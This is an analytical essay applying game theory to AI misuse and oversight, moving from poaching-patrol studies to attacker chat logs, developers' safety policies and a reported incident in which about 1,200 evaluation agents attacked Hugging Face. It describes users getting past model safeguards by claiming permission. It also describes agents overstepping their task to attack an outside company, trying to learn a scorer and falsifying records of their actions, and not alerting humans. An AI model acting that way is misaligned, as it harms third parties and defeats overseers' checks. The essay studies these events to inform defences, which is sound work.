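Designers of these patrols have largely stopped assuming that poachers play a best response. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* models them as boundedly rational, with behaviour learned from data. *Strategic Play By Resource-Bounded Agents in Security Games* (2023) describes the best-known models of this kind, in which poachers tend to choose better targets but don't always choose the best one. A later version allows different poachers to weigh the same considerations differently. The 2023 paper also offers limited memory as a possible explanation for such behaviour. Its simulated poachers have small memories but otherwise play as well as they can. Like people, they match probabilities, choosing each option about as often as it succeeds, and give too much weight to striking events.

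These modelling choices don't show how much better models of imperfect poachers fit the field data than models of optimal ones. But there is direct evidence against the textbook assumption that the follower observes the leader's plan. Between 2010 and 2016, rangers in Queen Elizabeth National Park logged 89,491 patrol observations. Only 2,063 recorded poaching activity, and 111 recorded a direct sighting of poachers. Poachers therefore seldom see a patrol, and may notice one mainly when their snares disappear.

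Xu, Perrault and colleagues (2020), in *Game Theory on the Ground*, used these data and similar records from Murchison Falls National Park to study how poachers react to patrols. They divided each park into one-kilometre squares and estimated the chance of finding poaching in each square from how attractive it is to poachers and how far rangers walked there in the current and previous periods.

The current patrol distance matters because rangers find more when they search harder. An earlier researcher had compared places where patrols intensified with places where they became less intensive, and found more poaching where patrols had increased. That pattern could arise even if poachers had not changed their behaviour. Rangers remove only an estimated 10 per cent of snares, so a modest change in search effort can change the count considerably.

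Xu and colleagues found that more patrolling in one period predicted less poaching in the next, after allowing for current patrol effort. A typical increase in patrolling (one standard deviation) lowered the odds of finding poaching by 4 to 26 per cent, depending on the park and the length of the periods. The effect of past poaching finds, which usually meant rangers had removed snares, ranged from 9 to 40 per cent and was larger than that of patrolling in six of eight comparisons.

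Xu and colleagues infer that poachers respond most to what they can see, and that better searches could deter them without more rangers. This is plausible, but part of the apparent effect of past finds could be due to chance. The model estimates each square's usual level of poaching from the same few years, so a better year will tend to follow an unusually bad one. The effect was largest in the yearly data, where this problem is worst.

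The study also suggests that poachers moved. More finds in neighbouring squares predicted more poaching in the square itself, with odds 47 to 75 per cent higher for a typical increase. Xu and colleagues interpret this as displacement, but a gang working a whole district for a season would leave the same pattern even if it were not avoiding patrols. *Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security* (2021) partly addresses this objection. It used neighbouring squares' patrol effort instead of their finds and again found more poaching next to heavily patrolled areas. This result may still reflect rangers sending more patrols to districts where poaching is already rising.

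Researchers have not settled whether patrols reduce poaching across a whole park. An earlier study of four protected areas found that more patrolling deterred snaring in only one, and only weakly. This could be because poachers mostly move a few kilometres away, or because rangers miss most of the snares. Xu and colleagues reject the conclusion that patrols are futile, and note that rangers could still use them to keep poachers away from especially valuable habitat. An AI developer could likewise accept that some misuse will move elsewhere if its defences keep malicious users away from its most dangerous capabilities.

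### What attackers typed

The closest equivalent for AI comes from attackers' own computers, where some AI tools log everything the user types. In *Keep going bro, you've got this* (2026), Cisco Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco, studied logs and other files from people who had used tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Nick Biasini, a technical leader at Talos, told Axios that attackers had exposed the files online by mistake (*Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, 2026).

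Users in the logs usually got past safeguards by simply claiming to have permission, and none used elaborate tricks. In one case a model warned that a bulk-mail campaign came close to phishing. The operator then claimed, without proof, that the recipients were his own former users, and the model dropped its objection and added an excuse of its own.

Some refusals hindered attackers. A person with little programming knowledge asked for a tool to overwhelm servers with traffic, supposedly to test his own defences. The model built a basic version but began to object when it became clear that he controlled nearly 2,000 television sets. He spent much of the rest of the conversation trying to persuade it to continue. The objections came too late to stop him getting the tool but made it harder to improve. Models also frequently asked apparent novices for proof of authorisation, but sometimes accepted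 a repeated claim instead.

A Spanish-speaking operator asked a model to find weaknesses in an application on the messaging service Telegram, and it refused. After a long attempt to persuade it, he switched to an uncensored model, one without such safeguards, which did the work quickly. In at least one case, his system went on to copy an application's database with records of more than 1,300 users. The only effect of the refusal visible in the logs was a delay.

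The most capable group had less need to react because it had prepared for the safeguards. It built a toolkit that broke into organisations, mainly in Southeast Asia, without human help, and it worded its instructions to avoid refusals. Talos found little or no sign that any model refused. The group resembles the follower in a leader-follower game.

These cases show that some attackers behave in each of these ways, but not how many do. Some of the people in them may not be attackers. One log came from what appeared to be a legitimate researcher looking for flaws in an authorised programme, and in several others Talos could not tell whether the work had a client's permission. The models had even less information for making that distinction. Biasini told IT Brew, in *What's the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?*, that it is hard to support professional security testers while keeping criminals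 from doing the same thing.

Stricter safeguards would therefore affect both attackers and defenders. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* calls this a "safety penalty" and gives an example from July 2026, when the AI company Hugging Face was investigating a break-in and its main cloud model refused to analyse the evidence. Talos adds that attackers meanwhile use unconstrained models freely. Its own logs support this claim less well, since most of the attackers it describes were using mainstream commercial models, which accepted their claims and so gave them little reason to switch.

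In the Axios article, Biasini advised companies not to trust model guardrails. Cisco sells security products, so this advice is also a sales argument. The logs are more reliable than the advice because the attackers did not write them for an audience.

### Banned accounts

In *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), Anthropic examined its own records of 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It compared the users' actions with a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques and concluded that AI was making attackers more dangerous. Anthropic selected the 832 from all the accounts it banned in that period because they contained enough detail to assess.

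Such a sample includes only accounts in which Anthropic detected misuse, and only if there was enough of it to analyse. It would tend to miss people who did one harmful thing and left, or who hid their purpose well.

Records of this kind have the least information about what banned users do next, which is what a planner most needs to know. Someone who returns under another name looks like a new user, and someone who switches to a competitor or runs a model on their own machine disappears from the developer's data. Axios reports that some of the attackers in the Talos logs appeared to be using AI accounts stolen from companies. Banning those accounts may inconvenience the companies more than the attackers.

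### Misuse that leaves no record

Suppose 200 malicious users are active, half careless and half careful. The developer detects 50 per cent of the careless users and 5 per cent of the careful ones. Its records then contain 50 careless users and 5 careful ones, so about nine in ten recorded attackers are careless.

The developer now introduces a safeguard that stops plain claims of permission. Of the 100 careless users, 60 move to another company's model, 20 learn to be careful and 20 carry on as before. The next set of records contains 10 careless users and 6 careful ones. Recorded misuse has fallen by 71 per cent, from 55 users to 16, but the number of malicious users on the platform has fallen by only 30 per cent, and none of the original users has given up.

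The Talos sample has a different bias, because its logs come from people who left files exposed rather than people a developer caught. Some were skilled operators, so carelessness with files doesn't imply a lack of technical ability. The sample probably under-represents people who run uncensored models on their own machines, because Talos relied largely on traces left by cloud-based tools. Cisco Talos' *Spy vs. spy* also says that most of the benefit attackers get from AI can't be determined from the finished malware.

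In the poaching research, Xu and colleagues could tell whether rangers were finding fewer snares because there were fewer or because they had searched less, since the rangers' GPS devices had recorded where they walked. An AI developer would need a similar record of its monitoring, including how many conversations it reviewed each month and by what method. It could also estimate its detection rate by running test accounts that imitate misuse and counting how many its reviewers find, though the accounts would only imitate methods it already knows about.

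Introducing a safeguard in stages would also help. The 1973 searches began at every US airport at once, so Landes had only foreign hijackings for comparison. A developer could turn on a new filter for a random half of its business customers and see whether misuse rises among the other half. A rise would be evidence that misuse had moved within the platform, but moves to competitors would still go undetected unless companies compared their records.

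### Simple attackers and learning attackers

In laboratory tests, attackers that learned from their failures beat most of the defences researchers tried. SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe* (2026) reports similar results from Cisco's own tests of 15 commercial models, where single requests got past the safeguards between 2.2 and 64.9 per cent of the time and attacks over several turns succeeded between 7.9 and 88.3 per cent of the time. But the attackers in the logs mostly asked for what they wanted, claimed to have permission, and got it.

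Selection explains part of the difference, since attackers who use subtle methods may also be better at hiding their files. A simpler explanation is that attackers work only as hard as they must. If a plain claim gets past the safeguards, attackers don't need a learning algorithm, and the logs then reflect how weak the safeguards are more than what the attackers can do. The two kinds of evidence would conflict only if attackers had faced strong safeguards in the field and failed to adapt.

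The Telegram case comes closest to such a test in the Talos logs, and there the attacker switched to another model without learning to bypass the first. Attackers in laboratory studies cannot switch models. Whether attackers leave or learn to bypass a filter matters to the developer, because the filter still protects its product if they leave but protects nobody once they can bypass it. The distinction matters less to the public if the other model is equally capable.

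Stricter safeguards would change the mix of attackers in such logs. If models began to require proof of authorisation, many of the novices would probably give up or do worse, since Talos found that they struggled even with a model's help. The remaining attackers would include skilled groups, users of stolen accounts and anyone content with an uncensored model. These groups account for a minority of the cases Talos describes, but they include the operators who did the most damage.

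## Field records: how developers and deployed AI agents responded

Some developers state in their published safety policies what they will do if a rival is less careful, whereas malicious users seldom announce how they will respond to a safeguard.

### Commitments that depend on rivals

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide which model capabilities are dangerous and what safeguards they need. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which introduced a revised version in April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, and would publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "more protective", presumably than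 the other developer's.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause at the time. Its conditions do rule out one kind of race to the bottom. If two developers both followed the clause, neither could lower its safeguards first, so neither would lower them. But a third developer that ignored the clause could lead both to lower their safeguards to just above its own level.

The condition about overall risk is also weaker when several developers apply it separately. Suppose a careless release carries a 2 per cent annual chance of severe harm, and five other developers would each add 0.2 percentage points by relaxing their safeguards. Each could reasonably call its own addition small, but together they would raise the risk from 2 to 3 per cent. The condition also covers only severe harm, which OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of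 people, or costing the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

It is debatable how firm the requirements were to begin with. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI has since called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but Axios reported in August 2026 that the company would rewrite its safety rules.

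In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The change makes sense for a single company, because a developer that pauses alone while level with a rival gives up its position and the danger from the rival's system remains. But in the 2013 race model, the leading team cuts corners when a rival is close behind, which is when Anthropic would not pause. If two developers had this policy and were level, neither would pause, even if both wanted to pause together. A promise to pause whenever the rival does would avoid the problem. A month earlier, the heads of Google DeepMind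 and Anthropic had both favoured such a joint pause, though Anthropic's head doubted that anyone could enforce it.

### Pauses and outside evaluators

The pauses of summer 2026 followed incidents involving the developers' own models. In July, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried out the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement-learning training and a hold on its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic reported that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after an agent got round a restriction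 on internet access, according to the Press Trust of India.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposes three steps: outside evaluators who work inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic unilaterally committed to the first step. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman then pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment. Three days after the essay was published, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

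Hosting evaluators probably delays a company less than a slowdown would, which may be why Anthropic could offer it without waiting for anyone. It could still make a joint slowdown easier. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms can sustain restraint if each sees quickly whether the other has stopped. Evaluators inside both companies might provide that information, if their terms allow them to share it.

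A model that assumed rivals' behavior was fixed would have predicted the pauses, since each company paused after trouble with its own systems. It would not have predicted the OpenAI clause or the change in Anthropic's policy, both of which depend on competitors. It would also have predicted no change at OpenAI after Anthropic's offer of evaluators. OpenAI changed its position within days, but this may not have been a reaction to Anthropic alone, because both companies had just had serious incidents and OpenAI had called for mandatory national regulation three days before Amodei's essay.

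Of the three remaining apparent reactions to rivals, two loosened commitments and one tightened them. Even if these were independent draws from a larger set of reactions, the usual 95 per cent interval for the share that tighten would run from about 1 to 91 per cent. They aren't independent, because all three came from the same two companies. They are also statements of intent, so they don't show how either company treated a particular model after a rival's release.

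### Twelve hundred agents and one test

The Hugging Face incident provides much more data because it involved many AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The agents were in an internal evaluation, not working for customers. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines their messages and transcripts. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

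OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must use one specified flaw to break into a program and retrieve a secret string called a flag. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks cannot be solved with the specified flaw. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95 per cent of the agents involved in the attack were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

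Within hours, the agents could produce the correct flag for any task, but their written reasoning shows that they didn't expect this to be enough. They had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by an unintended method. They therefore tried to learn how the scorer worked and to falsify the record of their actions. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, largely to look for clues about the scorer.

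OpenAI's version of the scorer never made this check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags. They behaved like followers in a leader-follower game who respond to the leader's published plan when the leader is using a different one. A planner who treated the agents as part of the environment rather than as players would have asked how many tasks they could solve, and would not have expected the scoring rule to lead them to target another company's computers.

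At first only about a fifth of the agents on the board took part in the attack, but the share rose above 90 per cent after some agents made new breakthroughs on 11 July. Wijk and colleagues had other AI agents tag the reasons that appeared in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. Each agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
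| Access to the scorer or information about it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators conclude that the agents attacked more to understand the scorer than to steal answers. The AI analysis rated understanding the scorer as the main motive for about 60 per cent of the 100, and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30 per cent. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help and hoped to find something useful.

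The agents also reacted to one another. One coordinator issued about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. Some agents with little running time left risked their own tasks to gather information for the others, occasionally under pressure from their peers. One agent recognised that attacking an outside company went beyond its task, but continued because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. Another decided the activity was malicious and stayed out. Three to six agents considered alerting a human, but none tried.

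### How far the motives can be trusted

The tags describe only agents who joined, so it is unclear whether those agents were more interested in the scorer than the ones who stayed out. If 97 per cent of the agents who stayed out also wanted information about the scorer, that motive would explain what the attackers hoped to gain but not which agents attacked.

The investigators didn't have time to check the tags closely. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis because many transcripts were millions of tokens long. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, which could make that agent's motives look better than they were. They also could not rule out that it had lied to them. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained actions that the agents had falsified, though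 the cases the investigators found were small tests.

Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI's premises for six days and could not run the internal research model themselves. They agreed the scope with OpenAI, which could redact non-public information, though they report no important redactions beyond those marked in the text. The scope excluded how training had produced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. A commenter on a forum copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, criticised OpenAI for setting restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. METR wants later investigations to look for root causes in particular training runs, which could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

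### A game with many small players

Each driver choosing when to leave for work has almost no effect on the traffic, but the traffic depends on all their choices. A mean field game models such cases by replacing the thousands of other players with one aggregate, such as the number of cars on the road at each minute. The modeller guesses this aggregate, works out each player's best response to it, and checks whether those responses reproduce the guess. If they do, the result is an equilibrium. With many players, it approximates a Nash equilibrium, and the modeller doesn't have to track each pair of drivers.

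In *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety*, Graber (2026) applied this method to the agents on the message board. Graber wrote the preprint, dated 2 October, with substantial help from language models and published the code so that others can rerun the calculations. In the model, each agent decides whether and when to attack before its running time ends.

A passing score is worth 1 and a failing score 0. Every agent on the board has a flag that it got improperly. If *π* is the agent's estimate of the chance that the scorer checks, submitting the flag is worth 1 − *π*. An attacker has some chance per hour, *ψ*, of making its own record look legitimate. This would make its flag worth 1, a gain of *π*. It also expects some chance per hour, *η*, of getting caught and scoring 0, a loss of 1 − *π*. Finally, the attack may uncover a method that works for everyone. The agent puts some value on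 this, and *c* measures that value per hour, which is larger when the board is fuller. Attacking pays if

*π*(*ψ* + *c*) > (1 − *π*)*η*,

that is, if *π* is greater than *η*/(*η* + *ψ* + *c*). Graber proves that if *π* is no higher than this threshold when the board is at its fullest, nobody attacks in any equilibrium. With invented values of 0.5 for *η*, 1 for *ψ* and 0.5 for *c*, the threshold is 25 per cent.

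| Change to the evaluation | Belief needed before anyone attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| Twice the expected risk of getting caught | 40% |
| Records ten times harder to alter | 77% |
| Records that nobody can alter | No belief short of certainty is enough |

If belief exceeds *η*/(*η* + *ψ*), which is 33 per cent without any change, every agent attacks at some point. A small difference in belief can therefore mean that every agent attacks instead of none.

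In the model, a more credible check gives agents more reason to attack. But in the earlier inspection game, an announced inspection made the customer comply, because the customer could not interfere with it.

In Graber's basic model, having more attackers mostly discourages others from joining. More attackers make a general method likely to appear sooner, which gives everyone else a reason to wait for it. This differs from a bank run, in which each depositor joins because others have, though the agents' behavior may resemble one.

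### What the model got wrong

METR published the times when each of 1,206 agents first read the board, started attacking and stopped running. Graber gave the model the arrival and exit times and tested whether it could reproduce six features of the attack. The table compares the basic version of the model with a later version, described below. Hours count from the start of 6 July.

| Feature | Record | Basic model | Later version |
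|---|---|---|---|
| Agents on the board that ever attacked | 57% | 54% | 58% |
| Share attacking during the 32 hours before the surge | 22%, steady | No steady phase | 21%, steady |
| Hour when half were attacking | 129.5 | 129.5 | 131.5 |
| Share attacking after the surge | 92% | 71% | 83% |
| Most agents starting in one hour | 100 | 309 | 117 |
| Running time left at arrival, attackers relative to others | 3.9 times | 1.3 times | 2.9 times |

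The basic model got total participation and the hour of the surge about right, but none of the 3,454 parameter settings that gave a usable solution produced the long phase in which a steady fifth attacked. It also predicted that late arrivals with little time left would attack, but mostly those with more time did. Its typical error on cumulative participation was 5.4 percentage points, compared with 4.3 for a plain S-shaped curve that has fewer parameters and doesn't model behaviour.

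Graber then let the attackers make the discoveries, expecting their growing capability to cause the surge, but the capability typically arrived about 20 hours after it. Players in the model know that discoveries will be shared, so they wait for others to make them. In the real incident, about a dozen agents made the breakthroughs and directed others, and Graber concludes that a model of interchangeable players cannot represent them. The model may also be wrong to have players wait, since Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of agents free-riding on others' work.

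The later version in the table uses the hours of six real discoveries as inputs and lets agents differ in how likely they think a check is. Each discovery doubles an attacker's chance of fixing its own record, so the probability an agent must assign to a check before it attacks falls from 91 per cent before the first discovery to 14 per cent after the last. Agents who are almost certain of a check attack from the start and form the steady fifth, and each discovery brings in others who are less certain. The typical error falls to about 2 percentage points.

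In this version no agent's payoff depends on how many others attack, so by Graber's own account it is not really a game. Agents still rely on one another for information, since other agents made and posted the discoveries. Graber says interactions between players explain which agents attacked, but this version reproduces that pattern fairly well without them. A stronger argument for including them is Graber's finding that an attack, once under way, can continue even when agents' beliefs are too low to have started it. That finding comes from the model, and the field record doesn't test it.

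The better fit is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the timing of the discoveries is an input to the model and nobody has measured the agents' beliefs. Graber chose the spread of beliefs to match the participation data, and only 88 of 3,001 parameter settings in this version fit better than the S-shaped curve. The transcripts could show whether about a fifth of the agents were nearly certain of a check, but Graber doesn't have them.

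No version of the model matched all six features. The remaining error is in the share of agents attacking after the surge. At hour 142, 565 agents were on the board, of which 39 had never attacked and 9 had stopped attacking. The model does not let agents stop attacking, although 28 of the 684 recorded attackers did.

### Changing the evaluation

One of the three possible remedies Graber draws from the threshold is for OpenAI to announce that the scorer doesn't check how agents get their flags. This would remove the reason to attack, but the evaluation could then no longer detect cheating. Adding the check would correct the mismatch between the published rule and the real one, but it wouldn't help, because the agents already acted on their belief that the check existed.

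In Graber's model, records that agents cannot alter would prevent the attack at any belief short of certainty, provided the agents expect some risk of getting caught. Graber admits that this is close to true by definition, since altering the record is the only benefit of attacking. Such records would not deter an agent that wanted something else, such as the shared credentials that 66 of the 100 joiners mentioned. An experiment by Huang and colleagues, which Graber cites, supports using unalterable records more directly. It found that AI research agents that learned a reviewer had caught them evaded the next review more often. Huang and colleagues recommend keeping the measurements outside the agents' control.

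The third remedy is to make detection more likely, for instance with decoy credentials that alert the defender when anyone uses them. The amount of detection needed depends on beliefs and abilities that the developer cannot observe. Agents may also stop expecting to get caught if they see others attack without consequences. OpenAI's monitoring did not raise an alert until 19 July, a week after activity on the board had died down.
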